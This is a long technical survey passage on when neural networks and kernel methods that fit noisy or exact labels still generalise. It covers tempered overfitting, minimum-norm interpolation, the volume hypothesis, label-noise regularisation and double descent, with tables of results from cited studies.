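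### Tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues argued in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) that real networks usually fall between benign and catastrophic overfitting. In this middle case, which they called tempered, the test error settles at a finite level above the best possible one. Overfitting is catastrophic if the squared error grows without bound or, in classification, if the student ends up no better than guessing.

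The nearest-neighbour rule is an example of tempered overfitting. It copies the label of the closest training point, so if a fraction p of two-class labels are flipped, it gets the true class wrong for a fraction p of new inputs, even with unlimited data. Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty overfits catastrophically.

For kernels, Mallinar and colleagues traced the difference to the eigenvalues. If the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−α), fitting the noise adds (α − 1)s² to the squared error in the limit of large samples. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i, and its error grows without bound as the sample grows. The Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak where the Gaussian is rounded, has α = 1 + 1/d for d-dimensional inputs, so the added error is about s²/d. These results use the approximate error formula from Simon and colleagues' work on the best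 penalty.

Mallinar and colleagues also trained large residual networks, which have shortcuts around their layers, to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. When the networks fitted every label, test error rose roughly one-for-one with the share of flipped training labels, and more data did not remove the effect. On photographs of the digits 0 and 1, networks whose training was stopped early approached zero error as the training set grew, even with flipped labels, but networks trained to a perfect fit did not.

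### Networks that fit wrong labels

Theorists have confirmed tempered overfitting for some simple networks. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) studied two-layer classifiers with a single input, built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The true class was always the same, and a fraction p of the training labels were flipped.

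For large samples, the error on true labels lies between constant multiples of p⁵ and √p. The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring points with flipped labels, because the network must give the wrong class throughout at least one gap between them. Under a stronger assumption about where training ends, the error is proportional to p.

*Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies regression with two-layer ReLU networks that have one input and the smallest weights that fit the data. When the labels are noisy, the networks' mean absolute error stays within a constant multiple of the noise, but their mean squared error grows without bound.

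The cause is the shape of the fit, which consists of straight pieces. The line between two training points is steep when they are very close together but have different labels. If a steep rise and a steep fall lie on either side of a gap, the network extends both lines until they meet, which uses one fewer piece but creates a tall spike. A few of these spikes hardly change the average absolute error but dominate the average squared error.

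Evenly spaced inputs prevent the tallest spikes, and Joshi and colleagues proved that overfitting is then tempered for squared error too. Exact labels from a function of limited steepness also prevent these spikes, because nearby inputs then have similar labels.

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to deep networks with binary inputs and weights. It analysed the smallest network that fits the data and a "typical" network drawn at random from all those that fit. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, both networks disagree with fresh noisy labels at a rate close to 2ε(1 − ε). For ε = 10% this is 18%, so they get the true label wrong about 10% of the time, like the nearest-neighbour rule. Choosing the smallest network therefore does not remove the effect of the noise. The proof applies only to networks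 with at least 16 layers.

### Why the number of input dimensions matters

When the number of input dimensions is fixed, a preference for smooth functions cannot make overfitting benign. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, February 2026) proves a broad version of this. It measures smoothness by a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to order k. An exponent p controls how heavily large values count.

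Their theorem applies when k lies between d/p and 1.5d/p. If a perfect fit to noisy labels has a norm within a constant factor of the smallest possible, its excess test error stays above a positive constant, however many examples there are.

The proof starts from the spacing between training points, which is typically about n^(−1/d) for n points in d dimensions. Placing a bump of about that width on each point fits the data, which puts an upper limit on the norm of the smoothest fit. A function within that limit takes at least roughly the width of a bump to get from a wrong label back to the right value, so each wrong label causes errors over a region with a volume of about 1/n. As n grows, these regions shrink but their number grows in proportion, so their total volume stays roughly constant.

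Exact labels create no such regions. A less smooth student can avoid them even when some labels are wrong. Mallinar and colleagues give the example of a smoothing method with an infinitely sharp kernel, which fits every noisy label through extremely narrow spikes and overfits benignly.

In high dimensions, random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so fitting a wrong label at one training point hardly affects predictions elsewhere. Kornowski and colleagues proved that overfitting in their two-layer classifiers generally becomes benign when the dimension grows as a large enough power of the sample size. In their experiments, the change was gradual as the dimension increased. The proof relied on bias terms, the constants added inside each unit, and networks without them can overfit catastrophically.

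Earlier theorems of this kind required the input dimension to be at least about n² log n, where n is the number of training examples. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) reduced the requirement to a multiple of n for one type of two-layer network. Inputs in common practice still have far fewer dimensions than this. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images with only 3,072 numbers each.

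### Storing wrong labels without using them

Benign and tempered students both fit every wrong label, so the amount they memorise cannot explain the difference between them. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (November 2026), Nikolaou separates what a student stores from what it expresses.

Storage is the information about the training labels that the trained model holds beyond what can be inferred from the training inputs alone. Expression is the entropy of the student's predictions at one new input when the student is retrained many times, each time on a fresh sample. This entropy is zero if the predictions are always the same and one bit if two classes each come up half the time.

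Nikolaou proved that every interpolator stores all the label noise in its sample. In his example, each input is a number from 0 to 7 followed by 16 irrelevant random bits, and the correct label records whether the number is at least 4. Random errors flip 20% of the labels for even numbers and 10% for odd ones, or 0.595 bits of noise per example. With 4,096 examples, every interpolator stores about 2,437 bits of noise.

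A "memorise-and-smooth" student keeps the training set as a look-up table. If an input is in the training set, the student returns the stored label, right or wrong. Otherwise it returns the majority label among the training examples with the same number. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so fewer than 1% of new ones are in the training set. The next table compares this student with four standard methods, all of which fit 99.9% of the training labels.

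| Student | Expressed information (bits) | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.1% |
| Random forest (a vote of many decision trees) | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting (a sum of small trees) | 0.406 | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5% |
| One full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1% |

Low expression alone does not guarantee low error, because a student that makes the same wrong prediction after every retraining has zero expression. But if the most frequent prediction is right, all of the excess error comes from retrainings that give a different prediction.

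For the minimum-norm interpolator, expressed noise, measured in squared error, equals the noise part of the error that Bartlett and colleagues analysed. In the linear example, the weak features store the noise, and it barely affects predictions on new inputs. Exact labels contain no noise to store, but predictions can still vary between training sets if each set contains too little information.

### Whether noise makes early stopping necessary

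The usual argument for early stopping is that a network learns the general pattern first and the individual label errors later, so it predicts best if training stops between the two. In October 2026, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested this on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* The 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs kept their original labels, while 1,400 cars were labelled cat or dog at random. They trained the networks for 1,500 passes through the data, without weight decay or augmentation (altered copies of the images). They tracked the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs and the share of the random car labels that each network had not yet fitted.

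The outcome depended on depth and size. The networks compared had about 1, 10 or 100 trained weights per image. Test error eventually rose in networks that trained only an output layer on top of fixed random features, and in smaller or shallower networks. It barely rose in the larger versions of convolutional networks with four or six layers, and of residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28. Test error in these larger versions was lowest after they had fitted all 1,400 random labels.

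Experiments with another loss function, augmented images and a varying learning rate showed the same pattern. So did experiments with training sets of 1,536 to 9,216 images and with up to 80% random labels in a residual network. When the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars, the larger deep networks again did best after fitting those labels, although some then became visibly worse.

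These networks reproduced every random label in their training data, but their squared training error had not reached zero after 1,500 passes. The random labels were also harmful, since the final test error varied substantially with their share. Part of that variation arose because more random labels meant fewer correct ones.

The result is hard to reconcile with Mallinar and colleagues' finding that early stopping clearly helped residual networks on digits. One possible explanation is that a few thousand images give a network too little information to tell cats from dogs reliably, and the resulting large error hides the error added by fitting noise. The experiments do not show whether this explanation is correct.

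Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also found a kernel model in which a perfect fit to noisy labels can be best. A share ε of the labels are random, and the rest give the sign of a linear function of the input. The numbers of examples and input dimensions are both large and in a fixed proportion. The kernel then splits into a linear part, which learns the rule, and a remainder that acts like a separate feature for each training example. The remainder can fit a random label without affecting other predictions, and it also works as a built-in ridge penalty. Let b be the strength of the remainder divided by that of the linear part. The critical value is

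b_c = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

which is about 1.45 when 20% of the labels are random. There are three regimes:

- If b is below b_c, test error falls and then rises, so early stopping helps.
- If b is above b_c, test error falls all the way to the perfect fit, but the built-in penalty is too strong and another kernel would do better.
- If b equals b_c, the perfect fit has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

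The harm from training too long can be small. For a kernel with b = 1.89, early stopping had no benefit until more than 26% of the labels were random. Above that, it gained a few tenths of a percentage point in the plotted range.

As ε approaches zero, b_c falls to 0.57 rather than zero. The labels are then exact, but they are the sign of a linear function, which is not itself linear, and with this amount of data the student can learn only a linear function. The part it cannot learn acts as noise, like the product x₂x₃ in the earlier example. A kernel with b below 0.57 would therefore benefit from early stopping even with exact labels.

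The kernel theorem proves that label noise does not always make early stopping necessary, and the experiments suggest that large, deep image networks can be among the exceptions. It remains unknown why, because the theory uses fixed features and does not explain how a network would learn features with the right balance.

### How few errors count as none

Slightly noisy labels can be treated as exact if fitting the noise adds much less error than the model would have with exact labels. The added error depends strongly on the model. In this table, p is the share of flipped labels in two-class problems and s² is the noise variance in regression.

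| Student that fits every label | Error added by the noise |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, large samples | p |
| Residual networks on two-class images | about p |
| Laplace kernel with d input dimensions, large samples | about s²/d |
| Linear model, 1.1 equally scaled features per example | 10s² |
| Linear model, 10 equally scaled features per example | 0.11s² |
| Linear model with 10 strong and 100,000 weak features, 1,000 examples | about 0.02s² |
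| Minimum-norm ReLU network with one input, squared error | grows without limit as n grows |

The figures are based on random label errors. If the same kind of input always gets the same wrong label, a student can learn the mistake as part of the pattern. The figures also describe average test error, and wrong labels that barely change that average can still leave a network vulnerable to deliberately altered inputs.

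The same amount of noise matters more in a larger dataset, as in the crossover that Cui and colleagues found for kernel regression. Suppose 0.1% of an image classifier's training labels are wrong, and each percentage point of wrong labels adds one percentage point to its test error. If the test error would be 5% with exact labels, the wrong labels raise it to about 5.1%, and treating the labels as exact does little harm. If a much larger dataset reduces the exact-label error to 0.2%, the same share of wrong labels raises it to about 0.3%, a 50% increase.

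## How one network is chosen when many fit the data

A network can fit every exact label and still be wrong almost everywhere else. It is easy to build one from a teacher network whose output is positive for one class and negative for the other. Reversing the sign of the teacher's output gives a network that gets every input wrong. To correct it on the training inputs, we choose a direction in input space along which no two of them share a position, and add a narrow tent-shaped bump, made from three ReLU units, at each position. Each bump's height is twice the teacher's output at that training input, so the network's output there exactly equals the teacher's.

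The new network has three extra units per training example and no training error. It is wrong on every input outside the bumps, so we can bring its test error as close to 100% as we like by making the bumps narrower.

Training does not normally produce this bad network, and two of its features suggest why. Its weights are large, because a bump of height 2 and half-width 0.001 has sides with a slope of 2,000. It is also fragile, since small changes to most of its weights would spoil the fit. Gradient descent might avoid this network because it tends to find small weights, or because very few weight settings produce such a network.

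### Gradient descent in linear models

In linear regression, as explained earlier, gradient descent from zero weights reaches the minimum-norm interpolator, the only perfect fit whose weight vector is a linear combination of the training inputs. To see why every other perfect fit has a larger norm, let w be this fit and v any other. Both make the same training predictions, so v − w is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of v is that of w plus that of v − w, so v is longer than w.

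Gradient descent from another starting point reaches the perfect fit nearest to that point. In the earlier training example, with features 2 and 1 and label 2, a student that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.4). One that starts at (1, −2) ends at (1.8, −1.6), which fits the label equally well but has a squared length of 5.8 instead of 0.8.

Classification works differently because the usual loss never reaches zero. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the student's output multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1. The weights keep growing after the student classifies every training example correctly, so only their direction can converge. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a linear classifier can separate the classes, this direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training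 inputs.

The gradient from an example with a large margin m is roughly e^(−m), so an example with a margin of 10 affects the weights about 22,000 times as strongly as one with a margin of 20. As the weights grow, the margins and the differences between them grow in proportion, until only the inputs nearest the boundary have much influence. This is why training moves towards the maximum-margin classifier. That classifier also has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, so it is the counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolator.

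### What theorists have proved about ReLU networks

These arguments do not carry over directly to ReLU networks, whose features change during training. *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* (Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch, 2023) reviews the known results for networks with one hidden layer. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved a maximum-margin result for classification with infinitely wide networks, but Park and colleagues knew of no comparable result for regression without a regularisation penalty.

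One convergence theorem covers networks fitted with a weight-decay penalty. It assumes that the labels are exact and that the weight decay shrinks to zero as the data and the width grow, but more slowly than both (log n)/√n and one over the number of hidden units. Under these conditions, the networks with the lowest penalised training error converge to a minimum-norm fit. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent finds these networks.

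Park and colleagues tested training without a penalty by fitting networks to the function |x| at 30 points, each between 1 and 2 away from zero. The data do not determine the function between −1 and 1. On that interval, the minimum-norm fits are the convex ones (those that never bend downwards), ranging from |x| to a flat line at height 1. Networks with 200 hidden units and small or ordinary starting weights produced convex fits, and those with small starting weights came close to |x|. With starting weights five times the ordinary size, the fits were often not convex unless training included weight decay. The starting scale and the penalty mattered far more than the choice among four optimisers.

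A network with large starting weights can fit the data by changing them only slightly. Where there are no data, it then keeps much of its random initial function. The same problem arose in the linear example where the student kept its random starting weights, and the same penalty fixes it.

Park and colleagues also trained networks of 12,000 units in up to 31 dimensions on a function that is 1 at the origin and 0 beyond a distance of 1. Averaged over directions, the unpenalised fits resembled the known minimum-norm shape, but only after the researchers rescaled that shape by hand. In 31 dimensions, the Adam optimiser produced a similar shape, but the sum of squared weights was about ten times as large as with the other optimisers. A network can therefore learn a simple function without having small weights, even in this setting.

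The step size also affects which fit gradient descent reaches. Near a minimum, in a direction where the training loss has curvature c, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc. If ηc is greater than 2, the distance grows at every step. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima where the largest curvature is at most 2/η.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, translate this into a limit on the function for two-layer networks with one input. If such a network fits exact labels perfectly, a weighted total of the changes in its slope is at most 1/η − 1/2, where η is the step size. The limit is 2 for a step size of 0.4 and 99.5 for a step size of 0.01, so large steps rule out fits with many sharp bumps. They also rule out a perfect fit to any target whose total is above the limit, so a large step is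 a disadvantage when labels are exact, as a penalty would be.

Qiao and colleagues proved that when labels are noisy, gradient descent cannot settle on a perfect fit unless the step size shrinks roughly as 1/n². Their theory describes the minima where gradient descent could stay but does not guarantee that it reaches one.

### Guarantees for minimum-norm networks

If training does find a minimum-norm network, exact labels lead to strong guarantees. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) studies networks with one input, one layer of ReLU units and an additional linear term. Each ReLU unit puts one bend in the function. If the unit's input weight is a and its output weight is b, the slope changes by |ab| at the bend. For a given change in slope, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when a and b have the same size, so in a minimum-norm network half that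 sum, taken over all units, equals the total change in slope. The minimum-norm fit therefore bends as little as possible overall. A bump of height 2 and half-width 0.001 adds 8,000 to this total, so the minimum-norm rule excludes the bad network unless the target is extremely jagged.

Minimising the L2 norm of the weights has the effect of minimising an L1 norm on the bends, and minimising an L1 norm can recover sparse weights in linear regression.

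Hanin worked out how these fits compare with the line made by joining neighbouring training points with straight segments. If that line bends upwards at one end of a gap between points and downwards at the other, the fit must follow it across the gap. If it bends the same way at both ends, the fit may curve that way too, within limits set by extending the neighbouring segments. The fit is never steeper than the steepest segment.

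If the target's slope is never more than L, none of the lines joining the training points is steeper than L. The fit and the target agree at each training point, and the gap between them grows at a rate of at most 2L as you move away from it. With n evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, the error is therefore at most 2L/n everywhere. For L = 5 and 1,000 examples, that is 0.01. No method can guarantee a much smaller error, because the target could rise or dip by L/(2n) between two training points without changing any label. If the points are random, the bound is larger by a factor of about log n.

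The bound does not survive label noise, which causes the tall spikes that Joshi and colleagues found in very similar networks.

For networks with many inputs, E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved a bound that also requires exact labels. They measure a two-layer network by its path norm. For each hidden unit, this multiplies the size of the output weight by the total size of the input weights and bias, and it then averages over the units. Let B be the smallest such average among all networks, including infinitely wide ones, that compute the target function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the perfect fit with the smallest path norm has a squared test error of at most a constant times

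(B² + 1)/√n × (√log(2d) + √log(2/δ)),

where d is the number of inputs. The number of inputs hardly matters, since going from 100 to 10,000 raises √log(2d) only from 2.3 to 3.1.

The proof first finds a network that approximates the target and has a path norm close to B. This network slightly misses the training labels. If there are enough hidden units, a small addition to the weights removes those errors, so some perfect fit has a path norm of order B. The perfect fit with the smallest path norm therefore has a norm of at most that order. Functions with a bounded path norm are too limited to match random labels closely on n inputs, so their training and test errors differ by at most order 1/√n. Since the training error here is zero, the test error is at most of order 1/√n.

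"Enough hidden units" means at least 8n² log(2n²)/λ² for n training examples, where λ measures how much the responses of random ReLU units differ between training inputs. The theorem assumes that inputs lie between −1 and 1, which makes λ at most 1, so 1,000 examples require at least 116 million hidden units. E and colleagues point out that networks with a suitable explicit penalty achieve the same rate with fewer hidden units. The target must also have a finite B, and learning a function with a large B may require far more examples.

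The most important assumption in both results, which neither proves, is that training finds the minimum-norm fit. Hanin thought it "plausible but by no means obvious" that gradient descent would find this fit even with a weight decay that fades during training. Park and colleagues' experiments with large starting weights show that unpenalised training can fail to find it.

### Counting the weight settings that fit

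An algorithm called guess-and-check has no bias towards any particular perfect fit. It draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits every training label, and repeats until one does. Chiang and colleagues used it in 2023 to argue for the volume hypothesis, which is that most of the space of weight settings that fit the data is taken up by those that generalise well. If so, gradient descent needs no special bias to find one.

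Random weights can favour simple functions because more weight settings compute them. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues explain this with computer programs in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024). Suppose a program is a string of 100 random bits, and the computer ignores everything after an end marker. A program that ends after 20 bits can continue in 2⁸⁰ ways, so it accounts for 2⁻²⁰ of all strings, while a program that uses all 100 bits accounts for only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In a neural network, an output weight of zero works like the end marker because the input weights of the unit it belongs to then make no difference.

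Buzaglo and colleagues turned this into a theorem for two-class problems with exact labels. Let p be the probability that one random guess computes the same function as the teacher. Guess-and-check will usually have found such a network after about 1/p guesses, if no other network has fitted the data before then. Since the guesses do not depend on the training data, we can treat them as a finite class of about 1/p functions and apply the classical bound for perfect fits to exact labels. For a test error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

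(log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

training examples. The factor of 3 allows for the number of guesses being random.

The remaining step is to find a lower bound for p. Suppose the student and teacher both have d inputs and one hidden layer without biases, and each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. The teacher has k hidden units and the student has K. The student computes the teacher's function if k of its hidden units have the same input and output weights as the teacher's units and the output weights of its other K − k units are zero. This fixes dk + K weights, so p is at least Q^(−(dk + K)).

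With 100 inputs, 5 teacher units, 1,000 student units and 16 possible values for each weight, the student must match 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 weights, so log(1/p) is at most 1,500 × log 16, or about 4,160 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The log of the number of all possible students is much larger, at 101,000 × log 16, or about 280,000 nats. For 10% error with 95% confidence, guess-and-check needs at most about 42,000 examples, while the general bound for this class of students gives 2.8 million.

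The number of examples this bound requires still grows with width. Each extra student unit adds one output weight that must be zero, which adds about 28 examples at 10% error. The increase is larger in deeper networks, because every unit that copies the teacher must also have zero weights from all the spare units in the layer below. With two hidden layers, 5 units each in the teacher and 1,000 each in the student, the total is about 18,100 nats. Giving each unit its own scaling factor, which switches the unit off when set to zero, reduces this to about 12,600 nats.

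The theorem also limits how common networks like the bad one at the start of this section can be. In the first example with 50,000 training points, fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ of the weight settings that fit the data have a test error of 10% or more. This holds for all but a similarly tiny share of training sets. A training method would therefore need a very strong bias towards these bad settings to return one.

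The theorem assumes that a narrow teacher network computes the labels exactly. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how narrow the teacher would have to be for their bound to match the error of real image networks on ImageNet. For ResNet18, which has 30% error, the teacher would have to be an eighth as wide, with about 241,000 weights. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists. The theorem thus replaces one assumption about the data with another, which is consistent with Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection to simplicity arguments. It does show that the architecture supplies the ordering of functions, without anyone listing the short programs first. Encoding the same functions differently could remove the advantage.

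### Random networks compared with trained ones

The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent behaves like guess-and-check. Chiang and colleagues reported that it does in small experiments, where they compared random and trained networks whose training losses were similar after adjusting for the size of the weights. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced the similarity to the starting weights.

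Peleg and Hein generated 2,000 trained networks and 2,000 random ones to tell the digit 0 from 7 using 16 training images. All were LeNets, a small convolutional design. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the random ones 82.8%. With a standard starting scale, the trained networks averaged 96.3%, while the change made no difference to the random ones. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then become tiny, and training effectively stops while the margins are still small.

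When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from random networks that already fitted all the labels, test accuracy improved in almost every case. Gradient descent therefore does more than find a perfect fit, at least with so few examples. Widening the networks improved those trained by gradient descent but not those found by random guessing. The trained networks also had larger margins, which agrees with the maximum-margin account. Adding layers made the random networks worse and either harmed the trained ones or made little difference.

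In theory, depth can also help. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, where the student learns a table of numbers as a product of several matrices. They proved that guess-and-check gets worse as the matrices get wider and better as their number grows. They also proved that it does worse than gradient descent when the matrices are wide, and they believe this is the first proof of its kind. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives a result more favourable to random fits, an upper limit on the number of examples they need to generalise. The limit was consistent with tests on 1,000 random near-perfect fits for linear networks of two, four and six layers.

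Guess-and-check is too slow for larger tests. If each guess has an even chance of getting each label right, fitting 32 two-class labels takes about four billion guesses. In a 2026 study, Yang and colleagues instead used a method from molecular simulation to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training loss and test performance. In many tasks with larger training sets, the typical low-loss network predicted at least as well as a carefully trained one.

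Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the disagreement came from the size of the training sets. They used small image networks in which every weight is either −1 or +1, with up to 600 training images in ten classes. Their method moves randomly through the weight settings, and the more often it visits a combination of training and test accuracy, the more it reduces the chance of returning there. The reductions needed to visit all combinations about equally often show how common each one is. The longest run took 645 hours.

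The table shows test accuracy for their basic network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among weight settings that fit every training label.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

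Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. Measured in percentage points, it shrank here too, from 30.2 to 13.5 on digits and from 27.1 to 9.1 on clothing. On clothing, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600, but on digits this ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2. Training with small batches of images at each step was less accurate on digits, and the ratio there fell to 1.4.

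These experiments are consistent with both explanations. The architecture alone raised the random networks' accuracy on digits from 28.5% to 75.0%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, and gradient descent then removed about half of the remaining errors. It is not yet known whether the difference disappears with tens of thousands of images and ordinary weights.

Volume might also explain why small training sets give worse networks. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) ask why training on a small dataset never produces the better networks that a larger one does, even though those networks would fit the small dataset too. According to the volume hypothesis, the better networks are rare among all those that fit the small dataset. For example, Peleg and Hein's narrowest network could predict well after training on 400 images, so good weights existed, but training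 on a few images did not find them.

### Failures that added label noise repairs

Both explanations can fail with exact labels. In two studies, a network fitted clean labels but predicted badly, and it improved when the researchers corrupted some labels during training. They redrew the corruption at every step, so the network could not memorise it as it could a fixed wrong label.

In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) trained a network with 240 hidden units on 240 examples drawn from the surfaces of two nested 60-dimensional cubes. Each example's label is the cube it came from. The largest coordinate, ignoring sign, is 1 on the outer cube and 0.7 on the inner one, so a network with 120 hidden units can compute the label exactly by checking whether any coordinate is above 0.85 or below −0.85.

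The student trained on exact labels reached zero training error but got 49% of new inputs wrong, barely better than chance. Cornacchia and colleagues then gave each label a 0.2 probability of being replaced with a random one every time the student saw it. A random label is right half the time, so about 10% of the labels were wrong at any step. Test error fell to 21%, although training took longer. On a typical input, the number of active hidden units fell from about 94 to 47.

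The improvement comes from wrong labels shrinking the weights. In a ReLU network, scaling up all the weights in one layer scales up the output. When the output disagrees with the label, the gradient step makes the output smaller, and Cornacchia and colleagues proved that a small enough step then shrinks the weights of every layer. Deliberate label errors therefore act like weight decay, even after the student has fitted the true labels and those labels hardly change the weights. (Weight decay itself can determine whether a network learns modular addition.) Too many errors ruin the network; if every label is random, either the weights shrink almost to zero or the hidden units stop responding.

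Neither explanation of good generalisation gave reason to expect success here. The rule needs 120 hidden units, so it is not a narrow teacher for this student. Even with 16 values per weight and no biases, Buzaglo and colleagues' bound guarantees 10% error only with about 206,000 examples, and the student had 240. The starting weights also had a variance of 1, which made those in the first layer more than five times the usual size for a network with 60 inputs. Peleg and Hein, and also Park and colleagues, saw training without a penalty generalise poorly when the starting weights were large, so smaller ones might have removed part of the failure here. Cornacchia and colleagues say that, as far as they know, such changes do not affect their main findings, which concern how many units are active.

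Inexact labels helped less on real images. Random label errors improved a network's test accuracy on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, Cornacchia and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly uncertain labels instead of occasionally wrong ones. Accuracy was just over 92% with or without it.

*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of failure can occur. Each input in the paper's setup has two patches. One contains a fixed signal pattern, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the class, and the other contains random numbers unrelated to the class. The signal always determines the label, so the labels are exact. But each random patch is unique, so a network can also fit the training set by memorising the random patches.

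The network has one hidden layer of squared ReLU units. Early in training, its response to any pattern grows in proportion to the response's current size. The growth rate for the signal, which every example contains, is proportional to the signal's squared length. For a random patch, which only one of the n examples contains, the rate is proportional to the patch's squared length divided by n.

Suppose there are 100 examples and the signal is a twentieth as long as a random patch. Memorisation then has four times the growth rate, so when the response to the random patches has grown 10,000-fold, the response to the signal has grown only tenfold. By then the network fits its labels, so the gradients fade and it never learns the signal properly. Huang and colleagues proved that when the signal is shorter than a random patch by a factor of more than roughly √n, ordinary gradient descent can make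 the training loss as small as desired while the test error stays at 24% or more.

Their remedy flips a small share of the labels at random in every step. If the network has strongly memorised a patch, flipping that example's label causes a large loss and a large correction, which limits memorisation. The training loss never approaches zero, so the network's response to the signal keeps growing. For n examples with patches of d numbers, the test error is then at most 2e^(−Cd/n²), where C is a constant. This bound is small only if d is much larger than n².

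The ordinary network's 100 training examples contained enough information to classify new inputs well. With 10,000 numbers per patch, the minimum-norm linear fit to the same examples would get about a fifth of each training output from the signal and the rest from memorised patches. The memorised part almost cancels out on a new input, so this fit would classify more than 99% of new inputs correctly. Here, the early growth in the squared ReLU network is harmful, whereas gradient descent's bias towards small weights in a linear model is not. Huang and colleagues also trained an image network on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the pictures. Flipping labels helped, and helped more as they added more noise.

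Guy Blanc and colleagues showed that adding fresh noise to the labels during training acts as a hidden penalty. According to Hanin, for regression with one input, the perfect fits that minimise this penalty are exactly the minimum-norm fits in his theorem. This result requires some assumptions about how to treat the slope of a ReLU unit at its bend. In that setting, adding label noise therefore favours the fits for which the 2L/n bound holds.

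## What extra parameters do when labels are exact

A model can gain parameters by taking in more input features or by using more hidden units on the same inputs. Both are called overparameterisation, but when the labels are exact, their effects are nearly opposite.

### More inputs

Suppose the label is a weighted sum of 20 independent features with equal variance, and a linear student trains on 100 exact examples. We then add irrelevant features to the student's input. With up to 100 features in total, the student recovers the true weights and its test error is zero. Beyond 100, the error of the minimum-norm interpolator rises as described earlier, reaching half the signal's variance at 200 features and 90% of it at 1,000.

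This curve rises from zero and has no peak. A peak appears when the student lacks some of the features that determine the label. Suppose 400 independent features determine a label with variance 1, where the first 20 account for 80% of the variance and the other 380 share the rest equally. If a student uses only the first k features, the others act as noise. When k is less than 100, the student's error on fresh labels is roughly the omitted variance multiplied by 100/(100 − k).

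| Features used | Variance omitted | Test error, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0.16 | 1.63 |
| 110 | 0.15 | 1.76 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.75 |

This is double descent, in which the error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold and falls again. Although the labels have no added noise, near the threshold the student does worse than one that always predicts zero. The error never falls back to 0.25 in the second descent, so the small model is best in this example.

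Like those in Hastie and colleagues' model with omitted features, these labels are not strictly exact. Varying the number of hidden units is a cleaner test, because the student then receives the whole input at every size.

### More hidden units

A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training changes only the output weights. Each hidden unit is one feature, and fitting the output weights is linear regression. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the exact test error of large random-feature models whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere.

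The table applies their formula to ReLU units, three examples per input dimension and a linear target function with variance 1. The second column is the share of the target that no combination of the features can express. The last column adds label noise with a variance of 0.2 but still measures error against the true function.

| Features per example | Share of target out of reach | Exact labels, no penalty | Exact labels, best ridge penalty | Noisy labels, no penalty |
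|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 1.63 | 0.28 | 3.43 |
| 1.1 | 0.13 | 1.48 | 0.24 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
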